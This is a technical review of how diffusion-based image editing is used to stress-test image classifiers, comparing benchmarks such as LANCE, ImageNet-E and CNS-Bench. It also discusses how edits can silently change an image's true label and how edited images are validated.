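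A filter discards edits whose meaning is too close to the label, because they might replace the labelled object. It also discards edits that mean nearly the same as the words they replace.

Stable Diffusion then has to redraw the photograph to fit the new caption and leave everything else alone. The program first inverts the photograph, which gives a chain of latents leading to it from noise. A new run with normal guidance would drift away from this chain, so the program adjusts the text embedding of the blank prompt, ∅_k, at every step k to

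```
minimise  ‖ z_{k−1} − S( ẑ_k, ∅_k, c ) ‖²
```

Here c is the original caption, z_{k−1} is the next latent on the chain, ẑ_k is the latent the new run has reached, and S is one denoising step. With the original caption and these adjusted blanks, the new run closely reproduces the photograph. This method is called null-text inversion.

Next, the program replaces the caption with the one containing "schnauzer" and applies Prompt-to-Prompt, trying several amounts of attention reuse. It keeps an edited image only if the image fits the new caption better than the old one and passes the CLIP directional similarity test that Brooks and colleagues used for their training pairs.

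The ResNet-50 no longer recognises the dog sled in the edited photograph. Prabhu and colleagues suggest this is because its training data contained few schnauzers pulling sleds. But the classifier's confidence also dropped when they replaced the huskies with other popular sled-dog breeds, so the drop doesn't require an unusual breed. The classifier may have learned to treat huskies as a sign of a sled, or the editor may have altered the sled and harness while redrawing the dogs. One image isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

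### How much accuracy LANCE's edits cost

Prabhu and colleagues selected 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes and produced 781 edits. They chose classes that classifiers are known to recognise partly from context. They also ran a pass-through control with the caption unchanged, and a simpler version of the attack that replaces a random word. CLIP classifies each picture by choosing the label whose text fits it best.

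| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.42 | 56.25 |
| Pass-through | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.24 | 55.90 |
| Random word replaced | 78.81 | 81.91 | 85.79 | 50.13 |
| Targeted caption edits | 74.01 | 79.00 | 81.18 | 48.27 |

The targeted edits lower accuracy by 4 to 8 points, while the pass-through barely changes it. The images with a random word replaced are nearly as far from the originals by FID (51.6, compared with 55.4 for the targeted edits), but they lower accuracy less on all four models, so the kind of edit matters as well as the amount of change.

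The filters left some classes with many more edits than others, which weakens the comparison. If a classifier gets 90% right in one class and 60% in another, its average is 75% when both classes have the same number of edited images. The average falls to 70% if the second class has twice as many, although accuracy within each class is unchanged. "Swimming cap" had many edits and was also one of the classes where the edits were hardest for every model. Some of the 4 to 8 points may therefore come from the uneven mix of classes.

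The comparison between kinds of edit doesn't have this problem, because Prabhu and colleagues compared each edited image with its own original:

```
| p_y(x) − p_y(x') |
```

The measure is the absolute change in the probability that the classifier gives to the original label. Background edits changed this probability most, followed by domain edits. But the absolute value counts increases and decreases in confidence alike, so it ranks the edits by how sensitive the classifier is to them rather than by whether they make it fail.

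Fifteen people then rated 50 of the edited images, ten for each kind of edit.

| Kind of edit | Realism (1–5) | Edit succeeded (1–5) | Original label still plausible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 4.2 | 3.8 | 97 |
| Object | 4.4 | 3.6 | 94 |
| Adjective | 4.1 | 4.1 | 99 |
| Domain | 3.9 | 3.7 | 93 |
| Background | 4.2 | 3.3 | 93 |

Background edits had the lowest success scores because the editor sometimes changed the wrong region. The two kinds of edit that disturbed the classifiers most also preserved the label least often, but with only ten images per kind, the gap is too small to mean much.

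Prabhu and colleagues list several ways LANCE fails. They checked 500 captions by hand and found that the language model had made the intended kind of change in 89% of them. Some changes make no sense in a still picture, such as turning a photo into a video. Others accidentally remove the labelled object, as when changing a typewriter to a stapler removes the "space bar" named in the label. The image generator also adds stereotypes. After a change from "woman" to "lifeguard", it altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. Because LANCE works through captions, it will miss changes that are hard to put into words.

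### Benchmarks with a fixed list of changes

LANCE generates new edits for each photograph, so its results for two photographs may come from quite different changes. In other studies, researchers choose the changes in advance.

In *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023) edited 1,000 ImageNet photographs with null-text inversion, the method LANCE uses, and tested 24 classifiers. Their captions follow templates such as "A [class] in the fog" or "A pencil drawing of a [class]". They matched the templates to groups of classes, so that a tool could become metal but an animal could not. They report neither a pass-through control nor a human check of the labels.

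*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) generated new pictures instead of editing photographs. A plain prompt often gives pictures unlike those in ImageNet, so Vendrow and colleagues learned a new "word" for each class, a vector adjusted until prompts containing it reproduce ImageNet's photographs of that class. They adjusted the vector to match the classifier's training data, while SD-NAE changes the same kind of vector to fool a classifier. They then put the learned words into prompts for 23 changes, including "at dusk", "in the rain", "red" and "and a flower".

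They then used CLIP to remove pictures that seemed to lack either the object or the change. The filter kept 89.9% of the pictures in bright sunlight but only 48.3% of those in the rain and 29.9% of those with an added person. The accuracy figures for rain therefore cover only about half of the pictures, the ones in which CLIP most easily detected the object and the rain. Those pictures may also be easier to classify, in which case rain lowers accuracy by more than the figures show.

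Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, also generated pictures with a learned word for each class, but they varied the strength of each change. For each combination of class and change, they trained a small set of extra weights that pushes the generator from, say, "fox" towards "fox in heavy snow". A number s controls the push:

```
weights(s) = original weights + s · extra weights
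failure point = smallest s for which f( x(s) ) ≠ y
```

At strength s = 0, the picture is unchanged. The extra weights stay off for the first quarter of the denoising, when the composition is set, so the same fox appears in light and heavy snow. The benchmark covers 100 classes, eight styles and six kinds of weather or airborne dust, with about 32,000 pictures at each of six strengths, including zero.

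The strength of an edit affects which classifier performs best. When pictures gradually turned into paintings, a standard vision transformer did better than the others at low strength and worse at high strength. A benchmark with a single "make it a painting" setting would have shown only one of these results. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) uses a similar design with newer editors, including Gemini 3 Pro Image, and fades in a new background over 20 levels. But it tests people and vision-language models on new names for objects, so it doesn't measure errors on a fixed list of labels.

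### ImageNet-E and its pass-through control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, didn't use text to steer the edits. They started with 4,352 photographs of animals, each with a mask that outlines the animal, and applied eleven changes to every photograph. To change a background, their program denoises the picture while pushing the background towards more or less visual detail, which it measures by the total strength of the frequencies in the image. After each step it restores the animal:

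```
x_{t−1} = M ⊙ (original with matching noise)
        + (1 − M) ⊙ (denoised background)
```

M is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. The program can use the same blending to place a smaller, moved or rotated copy of the animal in the scene.

In the pass-through control, the program adds noise and then removes it without guiding the background toward any particular change. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, averaged over the 14 conventionally trained classifiers that Li and colleagues tested.

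| Change | Average of 14 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.3 | 1.97 | 0.69 |
| Plainer background | 5.9 | 7.30 | 3.75 |
| Busier background | 8.5 | 13.35 | 4.86 |
| Background from another photograph | 11.2 | 13.34 | 6.04 |
| Background optimised against a classifier | 26.4 | 29.92 | 16.49 |
| Animal as large as possible | 1.8 | 2.71 | 0.99 |
| Animal reduced to 10% of the picture | 5.3 | 7.25 | 2.25 |
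| Animal reduced to 5% | 17.3 | 21.26 | 9.47 |
| Animal reduced to 5% and moved | 21.4 | 26.46 | 12.40 |
| Animal rotated | 17.8 | 25.12 | 13.01 |

Li and colleagues call the pass-through loss negligible compared with the losses from the changes themselves, which is fair for the larger changes but not for a plainer background. There, the pass-through loss is more than a quarter of ResNet-50's total loss and about 42% of the total for CLIP without extra training (4.88 of 11.56 points). Subtracting the pass-through loss from the total gives only a rough estimate of the change's own effect, since some images may fail for both reasons.

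The control is also weak evidence about editors that redraw the animal, because this program puts the animal's original pixels back. LANCE's pass-through is more relevant to those editors because it regenerates the whole picture, and it caused a loss of at most 0.35 points. *PRISM* (2025) reports a similar result for medical images. A classifier's scores hardly changed after a diffusion model reconstructed the scans, although the model reproduced small text in them poorly. These results make it unlikely that compression alone causes large losses, but they don't rule out damage that begins only when the caption changes, because a pass-through control can't measure it.

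When pictures are generated from scratch, a classifier's accuracy also depends on how the generator draws the object, even without added snow or a new style. Dünkel and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly labelled 68% of Stable Diffusion's ordinary pictures and 74% of those made with the learned words.

### Style, colour and material

Mofayezi and Medghalchi's results allow the most direct comparison between kinds of described change. The table shows the points of accuracy lost.

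| Change | Average of 24 classifiers | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, such as desert or the moon | 11.7 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| Weather | 14.4 | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| Colour | 17.6 | 18.3 | 16.4 |
| Material | 20.7 | 23.0 | 19.0 |
| Drawing or painting | 30.8 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

Changes of style were also hard for classifiers in the other studies. When Prabhu and colleagues turned photos into paintings, ResNet-50's accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 classes. Vendrow and colleagues plotted pencil sketches and embroidery separately from the other changes in their benchmark because their effects were so different. These studies made their pictures with different methods, so the agreement between them can't be due to a fault in one editor.

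A drawing lacks much of what a classifier learned to use, such as the texture of fur, so the failures are not very surprising. The list of labels may also contribute. Dünkel and colleagues found that many classifiers failed suddenly once the cartoon style reached a strength of 1.5. ImageNet has a "comic book" label, and they suggest that some classifiers may have switched to it. For a cartoon of a fox, that label is wrong about the animal but is a defensible description of the whole picture.

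Colour changes reduced classifiers' performance more than changes of weather or scene in Mofayezi and Medghalchi's test. That fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that "green" was the most common word in their successful prompts. In LANCE, however, adjective edits changed the classifiers' confidence less than background and domain edits did. This is probably because adjective edits range from making a hockey puck "rustic" or "large", which may hardly alter the picture, to painting a whole animal blue, which alters most of it.

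Editors also sometimes put colours in the wrong place. In *SafeFix* (2025), an attempt to make a person's hair red left the hair unchanged and tinted the background. If the classifier then made a mistake, a script would count it as a failure on red hair. Such faults were occasional, since a vision-language model judged over 90% of the generated images correct.

The accuracy loss for material is harder to compare with the other losses because the metal, wood, glass, brick and gold edits apply only to furniture, tools and structures, while the original accuracy covers all the classes. If classifiers are less accurate on these objects even without edits, the material edits reduced accuracy less than the table suggests.

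### Background, weather and light

Background changes are the most disruptive kind in LANCE and the least disruptive in Mofayezi and Medghalchi's table. The choice of classes probably explains much of the disagreement. For LANCE, Prabhu and colleagues deliberately chose classes such as "dog sled" and "balance beam", which classifiers tend to recognise from their surroundings. They also counted weather changes as background edits, and measured changes in confidence rather than accuracy.

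The results for animals agree better. Text-guided changes of context, which also redraw the animal, lowered accuracy by 11.5 points across the 24 classifiers on Mofayezi and Medghalchi's 100 animal photographs. In *ImageNet-E*, swapping in the background of another photograph lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, even though the animal's pixels stayed in place. The close match may be partly luck, because the text-guided test used a small sample and included scenes such as the moon, but the *ImageNet-E* result shows that accuracy can fall this much without any damage to the animal.

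In *ImageNet-E*, plainer backgrounds lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 5.9 points on average, so clutter isn't the only problem. This may be partly because classifiers use the original surroundings as a clue. A busy background can also suggest a different label. In one example, ResNet-50 changed its label for a night snake to "spider web" after the edit. The mistake is more understandable if the new background resembled a web.

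For the row on optimised backgrounds, Li and colleagues replaced the measure of visual detail with the loss of a separate classifier. Even this light search increased the average drop in accuracy from 8.5 to 26.4 points, although the animal's pixels stayed the same and the attack didn't use the parameters of the classifiers in the table.

The choice of editor seems to matter a great deal for weather edits. Mofayezi and Medghalchi's weather edits lowered a Swin-B's accuracy by 15.6 points, while Liu and colleagues' plain snow edits lowered one's by only 1.8. The photographs differ, and the first set also includes fog and rain, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Liu and colleagues' editor, InstructPix2Pix, may have added too little snow, or Mofayezi and Medghalchi's null-text inversion may have changed too much of the object. Neither study measured how strong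 the added weather was.

Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on images with generated snow, rain and fog at several strengths. Accuracy stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, most of all in fog, which can hide the object. The classifier did worse on real photographs of bad weather than on the generated images, which suggests that artefacts from the generator did not cause most of the errors. Dünkel and colleagues think the real photographs were harder partly because they also differed in size, noise and quality.

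A newer editor can still make unwanted changes. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows a weather edit that moved vehicles and changed their colours, and another that failed to turn a sunny scene cloudy.

There are fewer figures for light alone. Vendrow and colleagues compared many classifiers' accuracy before and after each change. Studio lighting and water lowered accuracy by similar amounts, but classifiers that did better on unchanged pictures had less of an advantage under studio lighting than in water. Better general accuracy therefore seems to help less with unusual light than with an unusual place.

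### Size, position and pose

In *ImageNet-E*, shrinking an animal to 5% of the picture lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 17.3 points, more than swapping its background did. Li and colleagues moved only animals that they had already shrunk to 5%. The two changes together lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 points, so the move itself added about four.

Shrinking an animal in an image removes detail, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues say people can still recognise the small animals, but a small picture of one species may be hard to tell from a picture of a similar species. Enlarging the animal as far as possible reduced accuracy hardly more than passing the image through the editor without an edit.

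Rotating the animal's outline within the picture, as if someone had tilted the camera, lowered accuracy by 17.8 points. The animal's posture doesn't change. The correct label for an upside-down fox is still "fox", but photographs of upside-down foxes are rare.

None of the text-guided benchmarks has a separate category for pose, probably because the editor would have to redraw the animal's body. The best text-based evidence about pose comes from the searches over words, which found that classifiers failed on "stretching" animals and the rear view of a minivan. Those tests changed several things at once, so the share of failures due to pose is unknown.

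### Objects added or removed

Changing the other objects in a scene sometimes has a large effect on a classifier. In an example from Prabhu and colleagues, ResNet-50 became much less confident that a picture showed a patio when bicycles replaced the benches. They warn that such examples concern single images and that more tests would be needed to support a general conclusion about the class.

Vendrow and colleagues found that grass lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on generated pictures of plates, but by much less than their first test suggested. When they asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", ResNet-50 labelled only 2% of the pictures correctly. When they instead used the word they had learned for ImageNet's plates, accuracy was 75% on pictures with grass, compared with 90% on ordinary pictures.

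The plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but nearly all the plates Stable Diffusion had drawn were empty. Vendrow and colleagues therefore used the learned word to generate empty plates, and accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, which confirmed that the missing food was the main cause. The classifier should still recognize an empty plate, so the weakness was real, but the original prompt had made the grass look like the cause.

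## How does an edit change the true label?

An edit can change a picture's true label because of how the prompt is worded, because the editor changes more than the user asked, or because two labels are so similar that a small change turns one into the other. Such label changes may be rare among all edits, but they are much more common among the images an attacker keeps, which are the ones the classifier no longer labels as before. Under simple assumptions, a rate of 2% among all edits becomes 28% among the attack's apparent successes. Researchers who want to explain a classifier's decisions run nearly the same search, but they change the class on purpose.

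### Changes that the wording causes

Some instructions change an attribute that people use to recognise the object. An editor can't apply "make it brown" to a green mamba without turning it into another snake. Colour matters less for other categories. A green jeep painted red is still a jeep, so a ban on all recolouring would rule out many harmless edits. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the jeep edit as an example to follow, and it then wrote instructions such as "make it silver" and "make it fully white", which would be safe for a car but could turn a red fox into an Arctic fox.

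An edit can also produce an image for which no available label is correct, for example by turning a beer glass into an empty wine glass. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), a framework for studying classifiers with generated images, produced pictures of empty wine glasses that a ConvNeXt labelled "goblet" and a vision transformer labelled "red wine". The paper counts both labels as wrong because ImageNet has no class for anything in the pictures. Any label the classifier gives such an image is an error, but that error is not evidence of how it handles beer glasses.

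Liu and colleagues foresaw some of these dangers. Four of their rules for GPT-4 are meant to preserve the picture's content, but some of the examples they wrote by hand come close to breaking those rules.

| Rule for GPT-4 | Edit the rule forbids | Handwritten example that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each object's category | Beer glass to wine glass | Change a woman's jacket to a cape |
| Keep natural attributes | Recolour a green mamba | Make a chinchilla white |
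| Keep the scene plausible | Green rock under an orangutan | Put a bug on a car on Mars |
| Avoid drastic changes to the whole picture | Move an indoor scene outdoors | Turn a photo of a rifle into a drawing |

Most of these examples don't risk changing the true label, because the edit alters something other than the labelled object. The photo of the chinchilla is labelled "syringe", and the photo of the woman is labelled "vending machine". But GPT-4 might learn from the chinchilla example that whitening an animal is fine, and then do it in a photo where the animal is the labelled object.

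The rules also leave gaps. None of them forbids covering the labelled object or adding another object that has its own label.

### Changes that nobody asked for

A harmless instruction can still change the true label if the editor alters more than it was asked to, as when adding snow to the lawn also turns the fox's fur white. Augustin and colleagues found that changing one word in a photograph's caption produced a picture with a different overall structure, even with the same starting noise. Reusing the attention weights from the original, as in Prompt-to-Prompt, preserved more of the layout but still changed more than necessary.

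Whether an unwanted change matters depends partly on how close the neighbouring labels are. ImageNet labels a stone arch bridge "viaduct" and has a separate label for "steel arch bridge". An edit that makes the stone look like metal therefore changes the correct label. A similar-looking edit that only alters the shape of the arch doesn't, but it can still change the classifier's answer, which would be a valid failure. Augustin and colleagues found that a CLIP model mislabelled 14% of ImageNet's viaducts as steel arch bridges, and their edits suggested that the model relied on the shape of the arch.

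Sometimes the border between two labels is unclear before any edit. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the category is "notebook" but the caption calls the object a laptop, and ImageNet has separate labels for the two.

An image generator can also leave the object out. SAGE, the search method in *Discovering Failure Modes*, finds ordinary sentences that make text-to-image models do this. It starts with "A photo of a" and an object's name, and a language model proposes words that could follow. SAGE then optimises a vector constrained to stay close to one of the proposed words, adds the nearest word to the sentence, and repeats this up to ten times. One result was "A photo of a cat tracking bears". When the model generated pictures from this prompt, starting from random noise, 96% had no cat. A classifier that doesn't answer "cat" for such a picture is right, even though the prompt asks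 for one.

SAGE also searched over the starting noise with the prompt fixed at "A photo of a cat". It found regions of noise that always produced natural-looking pictures of something else, often just a background where one might expect a cat. A check only for distorted images would miss these pictures.

These rates come from SAGE's search for failures, so they don't measure how often a generator loses an object in normal use. An editor also has a photograph of the cat to work from, but it can still hide the object. One of Liu and colleagues' handwritten examples is "turn off the light", for a theatre curtain with a light shining through it. If the edited picture were dark enough, nobody could identify the curtain.

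### A second object or a new style

For a photo of a baby's crib, GPT-4 wrote the instruction "Add a teddy bear". The instruction follows all six of GPT-4's rules, but ImageNet has labels for both cribs and teddy bears. If the bear is large and in the foreground, a classifier that outputs "teddy" has correctly named an object in the picture, but its answer still counts as an error in the attack.

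A classifier's new answer is an error if nothing in the edited picture justifies it. Augustin and colleagues edited photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to strengthen one of a classifier's internal features. The surface of the water changed, and the classifier labeled both pictures "great white shark". Both labels were wrong, because the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

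Style edits raise a different problem because people may agree on what an image shows but disagree about its label. Some would label a sketch of a cat "cat", and others would label it "drawing". ImageNet doesn't strictly separate objects from depictions of them. Another of Liu and colleagues' examples is a photo of a dinosaur statue labeled "triceratops", a class that can't include photos of the live animal.

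Whether a stylized image keeps its label can decide which of two classifiers has failed. Augustin and colleagues searched for images on which an adversarially trained vision transformer was confident and a standard one was not. The objects kept their shapes but got smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and the standard model's confidence fell to zero. They treat these images as still belonging to the class, which makes the standard model wrong. For someone who accepts only photographs, the adversarially trained model is wrong instead. This is best settled before an attack begins, since one of Instruct2Attack's fixed instructions calls for a sketch.

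### Why selection makes the problem worse

Suppose an editor makes 1,000 edits to photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, and 20 of the edits (2%) change the true label. The classifier no longer predicts the old label on 19 of those 20 images (95%), usually because it correctly recognises the new object. It also misclassifies 49 of the other 980 images (5%). The attack's 68 recorded successes therefore include 19 (28%) in which the true label changed.

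With q for the share of edits that change the label, a for the chance that the classifier then departs from the old label, and e for its error rate on the remaining edits, the share of label changes among the successes is

```
q·a / ( q·a + (1 − q)·e )  =  0.019 / ( 0.019 + 0.049 )  =  0.019 / 0.068  ≈  28%
```

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every edited image has one clear true label, that no images are spoiled, and that the three rates are the same for every photograph. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't influence the edits and only selects from the finished ones, based solely on the classifier's answer.

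The next table keeps a at 95% and varies the other two rates.

| Edits that change the label | Classifier errs on 20% of the rest | Errs on 5% | Errs on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 9% | 32% |
| 2% | 9% | 28% | 66% |
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 83% |

A more accurate classifier makes fewer real mistakes, but the editor still changes the same number of true labels. When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the real mistakes fall from 49 to about 10, while the 19 label changes remain. About two-thirds of the apparent failures are then false alarms, so a success rate computed without checking whether the edits changed the labels becomes less reliable as the classifier improves.

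Retrying until an edit succeeds makes the problem even worse, because some photographs are harder to attack than others. Suppose the classifier errs on 9% of the edits for half the photographs and 1% for the other half, for the same 5% average. If the attacker tries each photograph once, 28% of the successes are label changes, as before. If the attacker keeps trying until every photograph yields a success, the share rises to 42%. An easy photograph takes about nine attempts, and the success is usually a real mistake by the classifier. A hard one takes about 35, and by then the editor has often changed the object.

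A gradient search alters the edits rather than only selecting among them, so it can raise both the rate of real mistakes and the rate of label changes. If Instruct2Attack raised the classifier's error rate on unchanged objects to 90% and left label changes at 2%, only about 2% of its successes would be label changes. If it also raised label changes to 20%, the share would be about 21%. The attack's objective, −log p_y(x'), rewards real mistakes and label changes alike. A term that rewards keeping the object discourages label changes, as the CLIP term did in Zhu and colleagues' search over words.

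SAGE uses a classifier to search for generated pictures that lack the requested object, and it shows that the results depend on how robust that classifier is. At first, most of the high-scoring pictures did contain the object, and the classifier had missed it. The researchers then combined a vision transformer, an object detector, a model robust to corrupted images and a classifier trained only on object outlines. When a picture had to score well against the whole group, people judged that the generator was at fault in over 80% of the failures. The generator's failures would be false alarms for someone attacking the classifiers, because the object really is missing.

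The same effect may help explain why Instruct2Attack's images transferred much better between adversarially trained classifiers than between undefended ones. If a classifier is hard to fool with small irregularities, the search may have to change the animal itself, which would change every other classifier's prediction too.

### Changing the class on purpose

A counterfactual explanation is an edited image that shows what would have to be different for the classifier to give another answer. Augustin and colleagues set three conditions. The classifier must give the new image a chosen target label y′, the image must look realistic, and it must differ as little as possible from the original. In a form close to the one that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give for two classes, the task is to

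```
minimise  d(x, x')    subject to    f(x') = y′   and   x' ∈ M
```

where d is a distance and M is the manifold of natural images. Instruct2Attack uses the same ingredients in a different arrangement, since it pushes the classifier away from the old label while limiting the distance.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, even start from PGD's update. With L for the classifier's loss and η for the step size, the two versions are

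```
attack:        x' ← clip( x' + η · sign ∇L( f(x'), y ) )
explanation:   x' ← clip( x' − η · sign ∇L( f(x'), y′ ) )
```

The attack moves away from the old label y, and the explanation moves towards the new label y′. But an attacker who wants a particular wrong label also uses the lower line of the formula, so you can't tell an explanation from an attack by the formula.

TIME, the method of Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, needs only the classifier's answers. It first learns new "words" for Stable Diffusion, vectors that stand for the general look of the training images. It then sorts those images by the classifier's answers and learns further words for each answer, such as "smiling" and "not smiling". To edit a photograph, TIME works backwards to a noisy latent under the words for the old answer, then denoises under the words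 for the new one. At each step it uses

```
ẽ = (1 + w) · e(z_t, new words) − w · e(z_t, old words)
```

so the picture moves towards the new class and away from the old one. The classifier then labels the result. If the answer hasn't changed, TIME tries again with more noise or a larger w.

With up to four such attempts, TIME changed the classifier's answer for 97.1% of face photographs when the question was whether the person was smiling, and for 89.9% when it was about age. Much of this success comes from larger edits. In a separate test on 1,000 faces, the weakest setting changed 30.1% of the answers and the strongest changed 95.0%, while average similarity to the original face fell from 0.90 to 0.63.

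*Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) distinguishes methods that use the classifier to guide the edit from those that edit independently and check the classifier's output afterwards. TIME falls between the two, because the classifier sorts the training images but doesn't guide the individual edit. If the classifier is good at recognising smiles, the learned words mean a smile. The edited person then really smiles, and the classifier's new answer is correct. This is a success for TIME, but in an attack it would be a change to the true label.

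TIME did worse with street scenes, where a classifier had to decide whether a car should stop or move on. It changed 81.8% of the classifier's answers but altered most of the picture. In one example, the red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared. Removing the red lights may make "move on" the correct answer, but blur alone should not. Because the edit changed both, we can't tell which one the classifier used.

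Augustin and colleagues' method, UVCE, does use the classifier's gradient. A language model describes the photograph, and null-text inversion reproduces it, as in LANCE. UVCE then swaps the old class name in the description for the new one, such as "cat" for "dog". This gives a first edit, and a search over the starting latent, the text embedding and the blank-prompt vectors improves it by maximising

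```
log p_y′(x')  −  w₁ · ‖ (1 − S) ⊙ (z − E(x)) ‖²  −  w₂ · ‖ (1 − S) ⊙ (x' − x) ‖²
```

The mask S is near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. It is defined over the latent in the middle term and over the pixels in the last one. E(x) is the original photograph's latent, and z is the edited latent. The penalties apply only to the background, so the search can redraw the object freely.

Augustin and colleagues chose target classes close to the original ones. For "red fox", changing the texture was enough. In a user study, participants said 76.0% of the edited images looked realistic, 81.3% showed meaningful features of the target class, and 89.1% changed mainly the object. Most of the edits therefore seem to work as counterfactual explanations. An image that fools the classifier without showing features of the new class is closer to an attack.

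To test a classifier for weaknesses, Augustin and colleagues reversed the mask, so that the background could change while the object stayed nearly fixed. When they strengthened or weakened a feature that responds to sand, the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically, although the crab itself barely changed. An attacker who wants valid failures should likewise protect the object and keep its name in the caption, whereas UVCE lets the object change and replaces its name.

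### What separates an explanation from an attack?

A common distinction between attacks and counterfactual explanations works for noise attacks but not for text-guided edits. In this account, attacks add noise that people can't interpret, while explanations change something people can recognise. Qiao and colleagues make this distinction, as do Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) in *Back to the Feature*, which extends counterfactual explanations to video. If Instruct2Attack changes a photograph in a small, realistic and recognisable way and the classifier gives a new answer, the image also fits this description of an explanation.

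Bender and colleagues set a stricter standard, that an explanation should show how the classifier behaves more generally. They argue that even a minimal, realistic change can amount to an adversarial example, because a classifier may have local irregularities among natural images too. To find an explanation that meets their standard, they train a smoother copy of the classifier and edit the image along the copy's gradient until the original classifier changes its prediction. They care more about revealing what the classifier uses than about how good the image looks. Wang, Che and colleagues object on similar grounds to the class name in UVCE's prompt, since the edit may then reflect how Stable Diffusion represents a class such as "cat" as well as how the classifier does.

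We still can't tell from this standard whether the classifier is wrong. In one of Bender and colleagues' examples, a classifier changes its answer from "blond" to "not blond" when the hair gets darker, and also when the person gets a beard. Both edits help explain the classifier, but only the beard exposes a failure, because it leaves the true label unchanged. Darker hair changes the true label, so the new answer is right.

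The definition of a counterfactual explanation doesn't mention h, the label that people would give. A valid failure has to meet the further condition h(x') = y. The same image can therefore be both an explanation and a successful attack, and the difference between a label change and a valid failure lies in the true label:

| | True label stays the same | True label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier changes its answer | Valid failure, if the image looks plausible | Usually a correct response, which an attack counts as a success |
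| Classifier keeps its answer | Correct response | Error, which an attack doesn't count |

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should involve changing incidental features such as the beard. Qiao and colleagues try to keep these features fixed, because changing them often gives misleading explanations even if the classifier relies on them. Bender and colleagues want explanations to expose that reliance. Their approach is better for finding failures, since a method that holds the beard fixed can't show that beards cause the classifier to make mistakes.

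In the lower right cell of the table, the classifier is wrong but the attack records a failed attempt. For example, an editor turns the red fox into an Arctic fox and the classifier still labels the image "red fox". This happens once in the calculation with 1,000 edits.

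## How are edited images checked, and what have the checks found?

Most researchers check edited images with automatic scores, but the usual ones don't measure whether people would still give an image its original label. People have judged the images in only a few studies. In the largest, they rated how altered the images looked, and none of the six attacks tested produced images that passed for ordinary photographs. Smaller studies that asked people about the label found that most plain edits preserve it, but this may not hold for images selected by a search. Liu and colleagues report no human check of the labels for Instruct2Attack, so the share of its successful attacks that preserve the original label is unknown.

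A check can wrongly accept an edited image that no longer matches its original label, or wrongly reject one that still matches and that the classifier misclassified. The table gives an example of each error for a photograph of a red fox.

| Check | What it measures | Lost label it can let through | Valid failure it can throw out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance bound, such as LPIPS | How far the image has moved from the original | A slightly altered muzzle that makes the animal another species | An untouched fox in front of a new background |
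| CLIP similarity | How well the image fits a text | An Arctic fox, which still fits "a photo of a fox" | A fox that heavy rain partly hides |
| Second classifier | Whether another model gives the original label | An Arctic fox that the other model still labels "red fox" | A clear red fox that fools both models |
| Vision-language model | The answer to a question about the image | An Arctic fox, if the question already mentions a red fox | A fox in such odd light that the model takes the picture for a fake |
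| Coarser labels | Whether the classifier's answer falls in another broad category | A fox that has become a cat | A clear red fox that the classifier labels "Arctic fox" |
| Human raters | What people see | A kit fox that non-experts take for a red fox | A believable picture that a suspicious rater rejects |

### Do attacked images pass for ordinary photographs?

In *SCOOTER*, 346 people recruited online rated images from six attacks. Each person saw 50 images from one attack, 50 unaltered photographs and six attention checks, and rated each image from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Three attacks change colours and three use diffusion models, but none follows an edit instruction. All six attacked the same adversarially trained ResNet-50.

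| Attack | Type | Fooled the classifier (%) | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 |

An ordinary significance test can't show that two sets of images look alike, because a study with too few raters would also fail to find a difference. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the average ratings differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points, unless there is evidence that they don't. All six attacks failed the test. AdvPP came closest, but its images scored 1.11 points below the real photographs, and it fooled the classifier less often than any other attack.

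The test was hard to pass. The raters had just learned about common alterations and were looking for them, so a casual viewer would probably notice fewer. The attacks also had to fool a classifier trained to resist small changes, which may have required larger changes. The raters weren't very sure of the real photographs, which averaged about +1 ("probably real") in four of the studies and less in the AdvPP and ACA studies. The researchers suggest that the more convincing images in those two studies made the raters doubt every image.

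*SCOOTER*'s definition of a successful attack requires people to give the attacked image the same label as the original, but the researchers asked raters only how modified each image looked. The ratings therefore don't show whether the label stayed the same. For example, a red fox edited into a perfectly realistic Arctic fox would pass their test despite the changed label, while a fox given purple fur would fail although it is still a fox.

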